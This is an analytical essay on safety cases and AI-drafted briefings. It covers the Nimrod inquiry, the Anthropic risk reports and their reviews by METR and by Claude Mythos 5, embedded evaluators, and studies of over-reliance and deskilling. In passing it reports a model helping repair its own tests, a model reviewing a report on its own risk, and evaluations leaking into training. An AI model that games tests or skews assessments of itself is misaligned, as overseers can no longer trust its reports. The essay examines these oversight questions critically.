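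If four claims are independent and each is 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 81 per cent (0.95⁴). In practice the claims depend on each other. A company can know that its model never tried anything only if it would have noticed an attempt, so refuting the claim about detection also removes much of the support for the claim about internal use.

### The Nimrod safety case

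On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had most likely reached a very hot air duct. The aircraft's safety case, written between 2001 and 2005, was meant to find dangers like this one. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in the Nimrod Review of 2009.

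BAE Systems, the company responsible for the aircraft's design, did most of the work. It left more than 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and about 30 per cent "unclassified", and did not give the Ministry of Defence these figures at the meeting where it presented the work as complete. The ministry's own team then rated the outstanding hazards, on what Haddon-Cave considered a hopelessly inadequate basis, and judged the fire risk from the duct tolerable. The ministry had also hired the defence company QinetiQ as an independent adviser, and QinetiQ endorsed BAE's work without reading BAE's reports.

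Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a shared assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Nobody expected the safety case to reveal any problems, so the people working on it treated it as paperwork. QinetiQ was supposed to check BAE's work but didn't.

A language model could have counted the open hazards in BAE's reports in seconds, and that number alone might have stopped the ministry from accepting the work. But if someone had asked the model to finish the case, it could just as quickly have written a plausible classification for every hazard, filling the gaps that were the clearest sign BAE hadn't finished.

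Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", and Anthropic later chose a similar name. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that they called *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* a risk report because it sets out how much risk they think exists, whereas "safety case" might imply that they had met a preset target. The name may help a little, but a company writing a risk report still has reasons to want a low estimate.

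### Can a model find hazards and objections?

Several researchers have tested models on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Leveson helped develop. Analysts list the accidents they want to prevent, draw a diagram of what controls what, and ask how each command could cause harm. An automatic emergency brake in a car, for example, could fail to come on, come on for no reason, come on too late or release too soon. The analysts then look for causes of each failure, such as a dirty sensor. The list of combinations for a large system is very long, and a model's work won't suffer from boredom partway through.

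In a 2025 paper, Yi Qi and colleagues had ChatGPT apply STPA to an emergency brake and to a system for managing electricity demand, and compared its results with those of human experts. ChatGPT was too unreliable to use without a person. When the work was carefully divided and an expert and the model went back and forth, the results could be better than the experts' own. Following common advice on writing prompts made no significant difference. In 2023, Simon Diemert and Jens Weber had asked ChatGPT to suggest causes of hazards in three increasingly complex versions of a simple system, and concluded that it might be useful to an analyst.

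Those experiments used early versions of ChatGPT, so a current model would probably do better. A harder problem is that comparing a model with experts can't reveal hazards that both missed, and those are the hazards it's most important for a safety case to identify.

Models can also produce objections to an existing safety case. Usman Gohar and colleagues tested this in 2024 on the safety cases of two systems, one of which protects CERN's particle accelerator from damage. The models found doubts that experts had already recorded and some plausible new ones. This is encouraging for an organisation that has no one to argue against its safety case, though someone still has to decide which of the new doubts are worth investigating.

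The evidence on drafting is less useful. In 2023, Mithila Sivakumar and colleagues had GPT-4 write safety cases and found its arguments moderately accurate and close in meaning to human-written reference cases. But resemblance is a weak test of a safety case, because the Nimrod's flawed safety case also looked like a sound one.

No AI laboratory seems to have disclosed how much of a safety case or risk report its models drafted. Anthropic has said more about how models help produce the evidence. It has admitted that Opus 4.6 helped repair its own tests, and has described using a model to find out how much harm a failed safeguard might have done. The safeguard was a set of filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make biological weapons. For eleven months, the filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic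 ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent in the period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from exercises in which people tested the model with dangerous requests. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

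That conclusion depends heavily on the transcripts Sonnet 5 didn't flag. Anthropic could test the model by planting dangerous conversations and counting how many it flags.

### Claude reviews a report on itself

Anthropic published the report containing this admission on August 14, 2026. The report also raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Claude Mythos 5 reviewed the section on misalignment, and its review is included there. Anthropic gave the model access to the company's internal Slack channels, documents and codebase, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew, or redacted too much.

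Mythos 5 took 24 minutes on the section, which runs to more than 65 pages. A person reading at two minutes a page would need over two hours to read it. Models read much faster, so 24 minutes isn't a fault in itself. But the model can't have opened more than a small part of what Anthropic's staff had written, and it had to guess which parts mattered.

Mythos 5 began its review by stating a conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." The conflict was more direct than this, because the section mainly covers Mythos 5 itself and an unreleased model called Model 2, according to the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Mythos 5 was therefore helping to assess whether it was itself dangerous. Anthropic later found the model to be unusually prone to biased reasoning.

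Even so, it found things to criticise. It called the section candid and largely faithful, but made three objections:

- One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- The argument relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, but that mechanism had failed repeatedly and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had redacted the whole of an incident that Mythos 5 considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published a less specific version.

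The leaked evaluations are the most serious of these for a safety case, because a model that has seen a test during training may have learned to pass that particular test. Anthropic published the report despite the criticisms. The Next Web reports that the company called them fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time.

Mythos 5 also disclosed that the decision to raise the risk rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. A reader who saw only the word "low" would not have known this. McCormack's summary of the foam briefing, by contrast, failed to mention that people disagreed.

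The reviewer could find dissent only because people had argued in writing, in places it could search. If staff leave more of the assessment to models, or settle their disagreements in unrecorded meetings, a future reviewer will find less dissent and may accurately report that there was none.

Zvi Mowshowitz had no inside access, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he points out a different kind of problem, one that isn't among Mythos 5's three criticisms. Anthropic thinks its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", although one of its eight main claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low". If one part of the risk is low, the total can't be very low. Anthropic may mean the rating to cover only misalignment that arises by accident, since it uses the claim about engineered misalignment to set that kind aside.

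Mowshowitz also doubts that "low" and "very low" have strict definitions, which makes it hard to say what anyone was disputing. After reading, he was slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected stronger arguments.

### What METR accepted and what it didn't

The nonprofit METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since a pilot in 2025. The pilot report covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the work people gave it. METR and Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, a group of employees, each wrote a review of the report. Both could see evidence that the public version left out, and Anthropic says it asked both whether its redactions were appropriate.

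Review and revision took about ten weeks, from the main draft on August 20 to the report's release on October 28. Both teams accepted that the risk was very low but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with them, and thought more discussion could have settled some of the remaining disagreements.

METR was harsher about Anthropic's next general risk report, from February 2026. Its May review covered the section on whether models could automate research and development, including AI research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model. METR thought the results were poor evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. METR also objected that the report overlooked the danger from AI that greatly accelerates research but can't yet automate all of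 it.

Anthropic had also counted one missing answer in the survey as a "no", which makes silence look like agreement. This can matter in a small survey. If 15 people all answer "no", the share of staff who would say "yes" could still be as high as 18 per cent, and a sixteenth person who leaves the question blank might be one of them.

METR agreed with the report that the risk was very low, but thought the report had failed to establish this. METR said that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence presented. It agreed because by then it had run its own tests of the model, and nobody had reported the model automating any important field.

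In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar position on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covered the section of the August report that Mythos 5 had reviewed. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

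This doesn't refute the report's claim, but it removes much of the argument for it, which is mostly about alignment and safeguards. It also means the reassurance will weaken as models become more capable, even if Anthropic's safeguards stay as good as they are.

Jurkovic and colleagues had less access than Mythos 5. They read only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They still made a more basic criticism, because they asked whether the evidence was good enough to support the conclusion. Anthropic had asked Mythos 5 whether the draft was faithful to what the company knew, which a draft can be even if the company knows very little.

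METR had much more access for its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low on July 15, the date the report covers. But it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of AI's contribution to research. Anthropic had said its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

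METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI. Whether that crosses the threshold depends on what "most" means and on how much AI was already helping before October 2025. If AI caused 70 per cent of the increase, for example, it raised the pace by a factor of only 1.7. Careful readers could easily disagree about whether the threshold was crossed, which is a good reason to make the evidence public.

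The public can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR lists what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. But they still have to trust METR's conclusion, just as the readers March and Simon describe have to trust whoever wrote the summary.

### Which objections changed anything

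| Reviewer | Main objection | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Stress-Testing team and METR, 2025 | Weak arguments and evidence in places | Anthropic revised its account of the main dangers and changed some training methods |
| METR, May 2026 | Survey too weak and partly miscounted | METR expected Anthropic to amend the public report |
| Mythos 5, August 2026 | Too reassuring in one part, with too much redacted | Anthropic printed the objections and called them fair |
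| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Evidence can't rule out misalignment | No change reported so far |
| METR, November 2026 | Models may have crossed a threshold | Five days later, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, for a different reason |

The 2025 reviews have the clearest effect on what Anthropic does. According to Bowman and colleagues, the work led them to substantially revise their account of how a model might cause a catastrophe. It also supported training changes intended to make models' written reasoning more honest and easier to monitor. Anthropic says it also learned from drafting the report, so the reviewers deserve only part of the credit. But they had several rounds to object and read the replies before the report was published.

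METR's objections in May might have influenced the August report. METR had published its original review alongside an updated one, so that a correction by Anthropic wouldn't erase the record of what had been wrong. The August report then included a test of whether models can diagnose problems that had come up in Anthropic's own research, which is stronger evidence than a survey. The test is in line with METR's advice to report other evidence, although Anthropic may have planned it anyway. Model 2 solved 62.8 per cent of the problems, and Anthropic thinks a score of 85 per cent would suggest that a model could replace its research staff.

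The November case is harder to interpret. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not because of what it had observed in current ones. METR's review may have hastened the announcement, or Anthropic may already have been preparing it. The company did not adopt METR's view that models from July might have been enough to meet the threshold.

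Readers got Mythos 5's objections on the same day as the report, whereas METR's reviews of it came more than two months later. But nothing suggests that Anthropic changed its argument because of the model's objections. Similarly, Anthropic had earlier published a model's objection about a missing test in the Opus 4.8 system card without adding the test. Publishing an objection is much better than hiding it, but it also takes much less effort than acting on it.

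These reviews also missed that the February report had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since corrected its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". METR's May review covered a different section, so METR was not at fault, but the omission shows how little a reviewer can do when a report leaves out a danger entirely. Outside reviewers may find more if they ask for the underlying records rather than reading only the finished argument, as with the fourth incident in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

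### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR the chance to do this regularly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them but can require certain redactions. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was still under the old terms, which allowed Anthropic to block publication altogether, though Anthropic didn't ask for any redactions to that review.

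On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each agreement has an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. An evaluator who may examine only an agreed topic is unlikely to find something outside it, such as a forgotten contractors' platform.

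Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and co-wrote the 2025 pilot report that METR reviewed.

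These ties would probably disqualify an accountant from auditing a company. METR's record is mixed on whether they affect its judgement. It agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in the pilot, May, October and November reviews. A reviewer with friends at the company might do that, but so would an honest reviewer if the risk was low. The reviews contain criticism that a friendly reviewer could easily have left out, such as the miscounted survey answer and the judgement that the evidence was inadequate. METR is already a better opponent than the Nimrod safety case had in QinetiQ, which was called the independent adviser but didn't read the reports.

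METR's size may be a bigger problem than its friendships. Gyges notes that METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Six people can't follow everything Anthropic does, so they will have to choose what to examine, perhaps with help from Anthropic's own models. METR also works for both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if it overlooks a kind of danger at one, it may well overlook it at the other. OpenAI's use of three more assessors should help, as long as they don't all interpret the same evidence in the same way.

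Anthropic can also end the arrangement when it likes, which a bank can't do with its regulator. Gyges thinks METR's staff will know that they could lose their access if they cause too much trouble. That could discourage dissent even if no one threatens them, just as fear of losing their jobs discourages analysts. METR could partly protect itself by publishing the terms of its access and announcing any change to them.

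Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims one at a time, which would make them opponents of the safety case in Leveson's sense. It also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo is one of OpenAI's assessors and so has an interest in the matter, but the record so far supports the warning. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of a risk report, but it had not requested one for the August report when Anthropic published it.

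## How can an organisation use machine briefings and keep the argument?

An outside evaluator usually sees a safety case after the company has settled most of its argument. An organisation can protect dissent earlier, and often for less money, by choosing who looks at the evidence first. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) compares the options with a mathematical model. The paper is written for safety engineers, who search designs for hazards, but it covers three arrangements that any office could use for its briefings: the reviewed draft, machine critique and separate judgements.

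### A model of who goes first

Suppose a company is building a robot to care for elderly people at home. A language model lists the ways the robot could hurt someone, and an engineer reviews the list. Siddique describes four ways in which the list makes the engineer worse at noticing what is missing:

1. The list frames the problem. If it covers collisions and mechanical faults, the engineer may not think about how someone with dementia would react to a warning signal. Siddique assumes that 80 per cent of the possible hazards stay in view.
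2. Checking the list takes up most of the engineer's effort, leaving 30 per cent to search for anything else.
3. Engineers doubt a hazard that the machine didn't mention, and keep only 70 per cent of the ones they find.
4. Managers see a list appear in minutes and cut the time for the whole analysis by 40 per cent, leaving 60.

In the model, these effects multiply to about 0.10 (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6), so the engineer keeps about a tenth of their normal ability to find hazards.

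Let h be the share of hazards that a person finds alone, m the share that the machine finds alone, and s the share of ability that a reviewer keeps. Siddique sets h at 85 per cent and m at 65. A reviewed draft then contains everything the machine found, plus a little of what it missed:

m + (1 − m) × s × h = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.68

The engineer would have found 85 per cent without any help. If the engineer goes first, the machine only has to look for the remaining 15 per cent. Siddique assumes that seeing the engineer's list costs the machine 30 per cent of its ability to find new hazards, and that the engineer accepts 70 per cent of its suggestions:

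0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.90

With separate judgements, nobody sees anyone else's list until the end. Siddique assumes that 12 per cent of hazards lie in blind spots that everyone shares. Three engineers and the machine together find nearly all the others, or 88 per cent of all hazards.

None of these inputs was measured. Siddique calls them illustrative and asks other researchers to measure them. The result depends most on s, the share of their normal ability that the reviewer keeps. With h and m as given, a reviewed draft matches an engineer working alone only if s is about 67 per cent. The assumed 10 per cent is far below that, but it is the product of four guesses. One is that an engineer with 30 per cent of the time finds 30 per cent of the hazards, although people usually find the obvious ones early, and those are the ones the machine is most likely to have listed already.

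The published comparison is uneven because the 88 per cent for separate judgements uses three engineers, while the 68 per cent for a reviewed draft uses one. The table instead applies Siddique's formulas to equal numbers of people.

| Arrangement | One engineer | Three engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Machine drafts, engineers review | 68% | 73% |
| Separate judgements | 84% | 88% |
| Engineer first, then machine critique | 90% | No formula |

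Separate judgements still do better, but by about 15 points instead of 20. The 84 per cent figure is odd because the engineer alone found 85 per cent of the hazards, and adding the machine's list can't remove any. The discrepancy arises because Siddique includes shared blind spots only in the formula for separate judgements.

The other fault is that the paper gives 74 per cent as the share of hazards the machine must find by itself before a reviewed draft stops doing harm, but the paper's own formula gives 84 per cent.

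A more serious concern for managers is that the formula for machine critique leaves out time pressure. Siddique says that this pressure also affects an engineer who goes first, but the 90 per cent result assumes that the engineer has all the usual time. If managers cut that time by 40 per cent too, h falls to 51 per cent and the final result to 67 per cent, slightly worse than a reviewed draft. Having the engineer go first helps only if the manager gives up much of the time that the machine was supposed to save.

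### If the machine is better than the analyst

Nobody knows whether the models of late 2026 find 84 per cent of hazards. Siddique points out that engineers can't count the hazards everyone has missed until an accident reveals one. A company could get a rough idea by giving a model the designs of its past products and checking whether the model predicts the faults that later appeared.

Some models already score well above doctors on written medical cases, which have known answers. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 doctors up to six cases each and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Doctors scored 75 per cent with conventional resources, 82 per cent when they answered before seeing the model's analysis, and 85 per cent when they saw it first. The model alone averaged 87 per cent.

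With h at 75 per cent and m at 87, Siddique's formulas predict 86 per cent when the person goes first and 88 when the machine does. The trial's scores were 82 and 85, so the predicted order is right and both predictions are only a few points too high. This is a loose test, because the trial graded diagnostic reasoning instead of counting hazards, and the difference between 82 and 85 could be chance.

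*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports a more recent trial, which used harder cases about kidney disease. Clinicians included the right diagnosis in their top three 37.2 per cent of the time without AI and 57.5 per cent with it. GPT-5 alone did so 77.1 per cent of the time, so leaving the clinicians out would have been the best choice if only average accuracy mattered.

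Siddique's formulas support the same conclusion. Once the machine finds more than about 91 per cent of hazards, a reviewed draft beats machine critique, but the reviewer adds less than one percentage point, a gain that would be hard to justify a salary for. An analyst may still be worth having to supply a fact that isn't in the file, or to catch a rare mistake that costs more than all the others together. Someone who has only read the machine's draft is poorly prepared to do either. Better models therefore weaken the case for reviewers more than the case for analysts who do some of the work themselves.

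A machine asked to critique a person's answer may copy it instead. In a sample of cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3 per cent when the model had. This happened even though the researchers had told the model to disregard the doctor's answer. An organisation can avoid such copying by running the machine in a session that doesn't contain the person's answer, and revealing that answer only when both have finished. This gives two separate judgements with only one person, with almost no extra effort.

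### Does it help to commit to a view first?

Researchers call anything that makes people think before they accept advice "cognitive forcing". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it.

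When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who were shown its suggestion immediately followed it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the forcing groups. Forcing raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8 to 27 per cent. People without the AI picked it 49 per cent of the time on the same questions, so forcing reversed less than half of the drop in correct answers.

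Forcing also didn't improve overall accuracy, which was 56 per cent without it and 57 per cent with it. These averages imply that accuracy on questions where the AI was right fell from about 72 to 67 per cent, so people seem to have resisted some good advice along with the bad. This trade-off is acceptable when following bad advice does much more harm than ignoring good advice, as it would for a briefing that recommends an acquisition.

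The three kinds of forcing produced similar results, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over a 30-second wait. People who were better at catching the AI's mistakes tended to like the system less, which suggests that staff will look for ways around it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes another experiment, in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. None of the three kinds of forcing it tested reduced the influence of biased AI recommendations.

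Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, used a task much closer to an analyst's than choosing an ingredient, which takes seconds. They asked 393 people to imagine sitting on a city council. A company that had polluted the water was offering to deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents of mixed quality and wrote an essay defending a decision. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use GPT-4o for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned points for valid arguments and for citing and judging sources, and lost points for errors.

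| Access to GPT-4o | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People given 10 minutes did best if they had the model from the start, while those given 30 tended to do better if they began on their own. The differences between individual 30-minute groups could be chance, but the overall reversal is well supported. It suggests that managers who want analysts to think first need to give them time, and that forcing analysts to start alone an hour before a deadline may make the briefing worse.

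People who had 30 minutes and used the model throughout also remembered less. They summarised the equivalent of about two of the seven documents from memory, compared with three for people without the model. This matters if the manager expects to question the analyst afterwards.

### What the briefing should contain

A manager can also ask for a briefing that sets out the evidence for and against each option and recommends none of them. In 2024 Thao Le, Tim Miller and colleagues tested this idea. They found that people made more accurate decisions and relied less on the machine than when it gave a recommendation, but ignored good evidence slightly more often. In an earlier experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues, a language model explained why a claim might be true and why it might be false. This reduced over-reliance on the model, but people were no better at judging claims than those who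 used a search engine.

The water experiment offers some indirect support. Zhi and colleagues measured each essay's one-sidedness as the difference between the number of arguments for and against the company's offer. Among people given 30 minutes, the difference averaged 4.41 for those without the model and 3.42 for those who used it at the end, although essays in both groups contained about five arguments. Eight people who had written only arguments against the offer added an average of about two in favour, all of which also appeared in the model's answers. So a machine can show people the other side after they have made up their minds, at least when they can change their minds in private.

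Giving both sides equal space can mislead too. If nine pieces of evidence favour a supplier and one weak rumour counts against it, a briefing with five points on each side makes a clear case look doubtful. The machine should give the source and strength of each point, and be allowed to report that it found little on one side.

A required section for minority views, by contrast, records what particular people think. US law requires national intelligence estimates to include the alternative views of the agencies that hold them. No experiment seems to have tested whether such a section improves decisions. It has limits, since the estimate on Iraq included the State Department's dissent and the case for war still went ahead. But investigators could later use the section to establish who had doubted the claim and why.

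A company could easily copy the rule, but a language model will readily fill an empty section with plausible objections that nobody holds. Each entry should therefore name a person the manager can call. If nobody disagreed, the section should list who was asked. Such a list would have been useful at the meeting about Columbia's foam, where nobody asked whether any engineers disagreed.

### Structured techniques

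Intelligence agencies also train analysts in structured techniques, or set procedures for examining evidence. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists the possible explanations, puts them in a table against the evidence, and looks for evidence against each one. A language model can fill in such a table in seconds, so the technique looks like an easy way to keep the argument.

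The technique's measured benefit is weak. In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared intelligence analysts who had just learned it with others from the same intake who hadn't. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final probabilities were slightly less accurate. In 2019 Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel reported that trained analysts skipped some of the steps, and found only mixed evidence that the technique reduced bias towards a preferred explanation.

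Arithmetic worked much better. Mandel and colleagues cut the average error by 61 per cent by adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging them across analysts. A company could do the same in a spreadsheet. It should still show the manager the individual estimates, because the average in the supplier example hid the estimate that mattered. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that attempts to train people out of their biases have had inconsistent benefits in medicine too. A completed table is useful if it gives people something specific to dispute, but it doesn't show that anyone has disputed it.

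### Someone to press the objection

Someone still has to pursue an objection raised in a briefing. The organisation could name a person who must look for problems and can take them directly to the decision-maker, much as a named safety lead helped teams of AI agents. The nearest real example is an office that Israel's military intelligence set up after the surprise attack of 1973. Its staff can challenge any assessment and send their criticisms straight to senior decision-makers. The service still had this office when it failed to anticipate Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023.

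One failure doesn't prove that the office is useless, and nobody can count the mistakes it has prevented. But people learn to discount someone whose permanent job is to disagree. The organisation could reduce this problem by rotating the post and letting the holder report that a plan looks sound. It could also choose someone who already doubts the plan. The person named also needs a right that inconveniences the decision-maker, such as the right to delay a decision for two days until they get a written answer.

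### Checking samples against the sources

An organisation can check a random sample of its machine-written briefings when there are too many to check in full. Zhi and colleagues did this with their own research, in which a language model graded the essays. One of the researchers scored 100 participants' essays by hand and agreed with the model 94.7 per cent of the time on whether an essay contained a given argument. That figure slightly overstates how well the model graded, because most arguments were missing from most essays and were easy to mark as absent, but checking a sample is still much better than assuming that the grading worked.

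Suppose 5 per cent of the statements in a company's briefings have no support in the cited source. Someone who checks 20 statements at random has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one that is unsupported. At five minutes each, the check takes under two hours. It should cover briefings that reviewers have already approved, because the aim is to find out what they let through.

To find omissions, the auditor has to read a few of the source documents in full and look for anything the manager would have wanted to know. If a briefing condensed 40 documents and left out an important point from one, an auditor who reads four at random has a 10 per cent chance of picking that document. Ten such audits of briefings with the same problem have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one omission. Sample audits can therefore show whether the briefings are generally reliable, but they offer little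 protection for a single large decision, for which someone has to read most of the sources.

### Keeping people who can do the analysis

All these remedies need someone who could have done the analysis without the machine. The most widely reported evidence that such people lose their skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. In August 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on hospitals that had introduced AI to point out these growths. In procedures without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the hospitals introduced it and, as Sánchez reports, in 22.4 per cent afterwards, a drop of about a fifth.

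The study compared different patients at different times, so something besides the use of AI may have changed. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warning against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before they used AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error narrowly excludes a decline as large as the one in the 2025 study, although the two studies counted different kinds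 of growth. Yuichi Mori worked on both, so the disagreement isn't between rival research groups.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a case that lasted longer than either of those studies. An accounting firm of nearly 1,000 people used software for seven years to track the value of its clients' buildings and equipment. When the firm dropped the software to simplify its computer systems, its accountants had forgotten how to do the work by hand and had to relearn it on the job. One accountant, who had been at the firm for 15 years, said she was uncertain how to carry out the task.

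The researchers conducted 25 interviews with 16 people and never measured anyone's skill, so the case can't show how much skill the accountants had lost. It does show how such a loss can stay hidden. According to Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, neither workers nor managers may notice it, and at this firm it came to light only when the software was gone. The accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) and may have been right, because the firm might never have needed the skill if the software had stayed and worked. But a company that relies on its analysts to catch the machine's mistakes needs their skill all the time.

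Junior staff may never acquire the skill in the first place. In the Norwegian trial, less experienced doctors found a growth in 31.9 per cent of patients before using AI and 39.5 per cent while using it, but showed no significant lasting improvement once it was gone. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported an experiment in which 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those who could use an AI assistant weren't significantly faster, and they scored 50 per cent on a later test, compared with 67 per cent for those who couldn't. Some people who asked the assistant to explain things did well, so it also matters how juniors use the machine.

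There may also be fewer juniors to train. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen estimated in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs. Economists dispute how much of the fall was caused by AI. Whatever the cause, a firm that stops hiring junior analysts in 2026 will have nobody with ten years' experience to question a briefing in 2036.

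Some organisations are trying to decide in advance which jobs to protect. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a scoring system from the AI laboratory of the bank Santander. One score covers the loss of know-how that nobody has written down:

0.4 × (how hard the knowledge is to write down) + 0.3 × (how hard it is to recover) + 0.3 × (how serious mistakes are)

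Each part of the score runs from 0 to 1, and a person keeps the job if the total is 0.70 or more. In the example given, a senior job that needs a lot of expert judgement and where mistakes are serious scores only 0.56, so this test alone would let the bank automate it. The laboratory chose the weights and the threshold itself, so the score is mainly useful for getting managers to argue about them. The system also gives a warning when machines do at least 80 per cent of the work in a process, but cancels it if a regulator requires human oversight at any step. That exemption seems too generous, because a law can require someone to approve a loan without ensuring that they could have assessed it.

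Regular practice is a more direct remedy. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their handling of the aircraft was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Analysis is closer to these mental tasks. An organisation could have each analyst write one briefing in ten without a machine and compare it with the machine's version. This would keep analysts in practice and show how the machine performs on the organisation's own questions.

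### What it costs and when to pay

Siddique gives the example of managers who cut a safety analysis from 40 hours to 24 because a machine has written the first draft. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, the reviewed draft costs $2,400. Giving the engineer the full 40 hours to go first costs $4,000, plus some time to read the machine's critique. Three engineers working separately cost $12,000 before anyone reconciles their lists. The gap can be much smaller when the work is short. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who followed the instructions took about 12 minutes a case when they went first and 10.5 when the model did.

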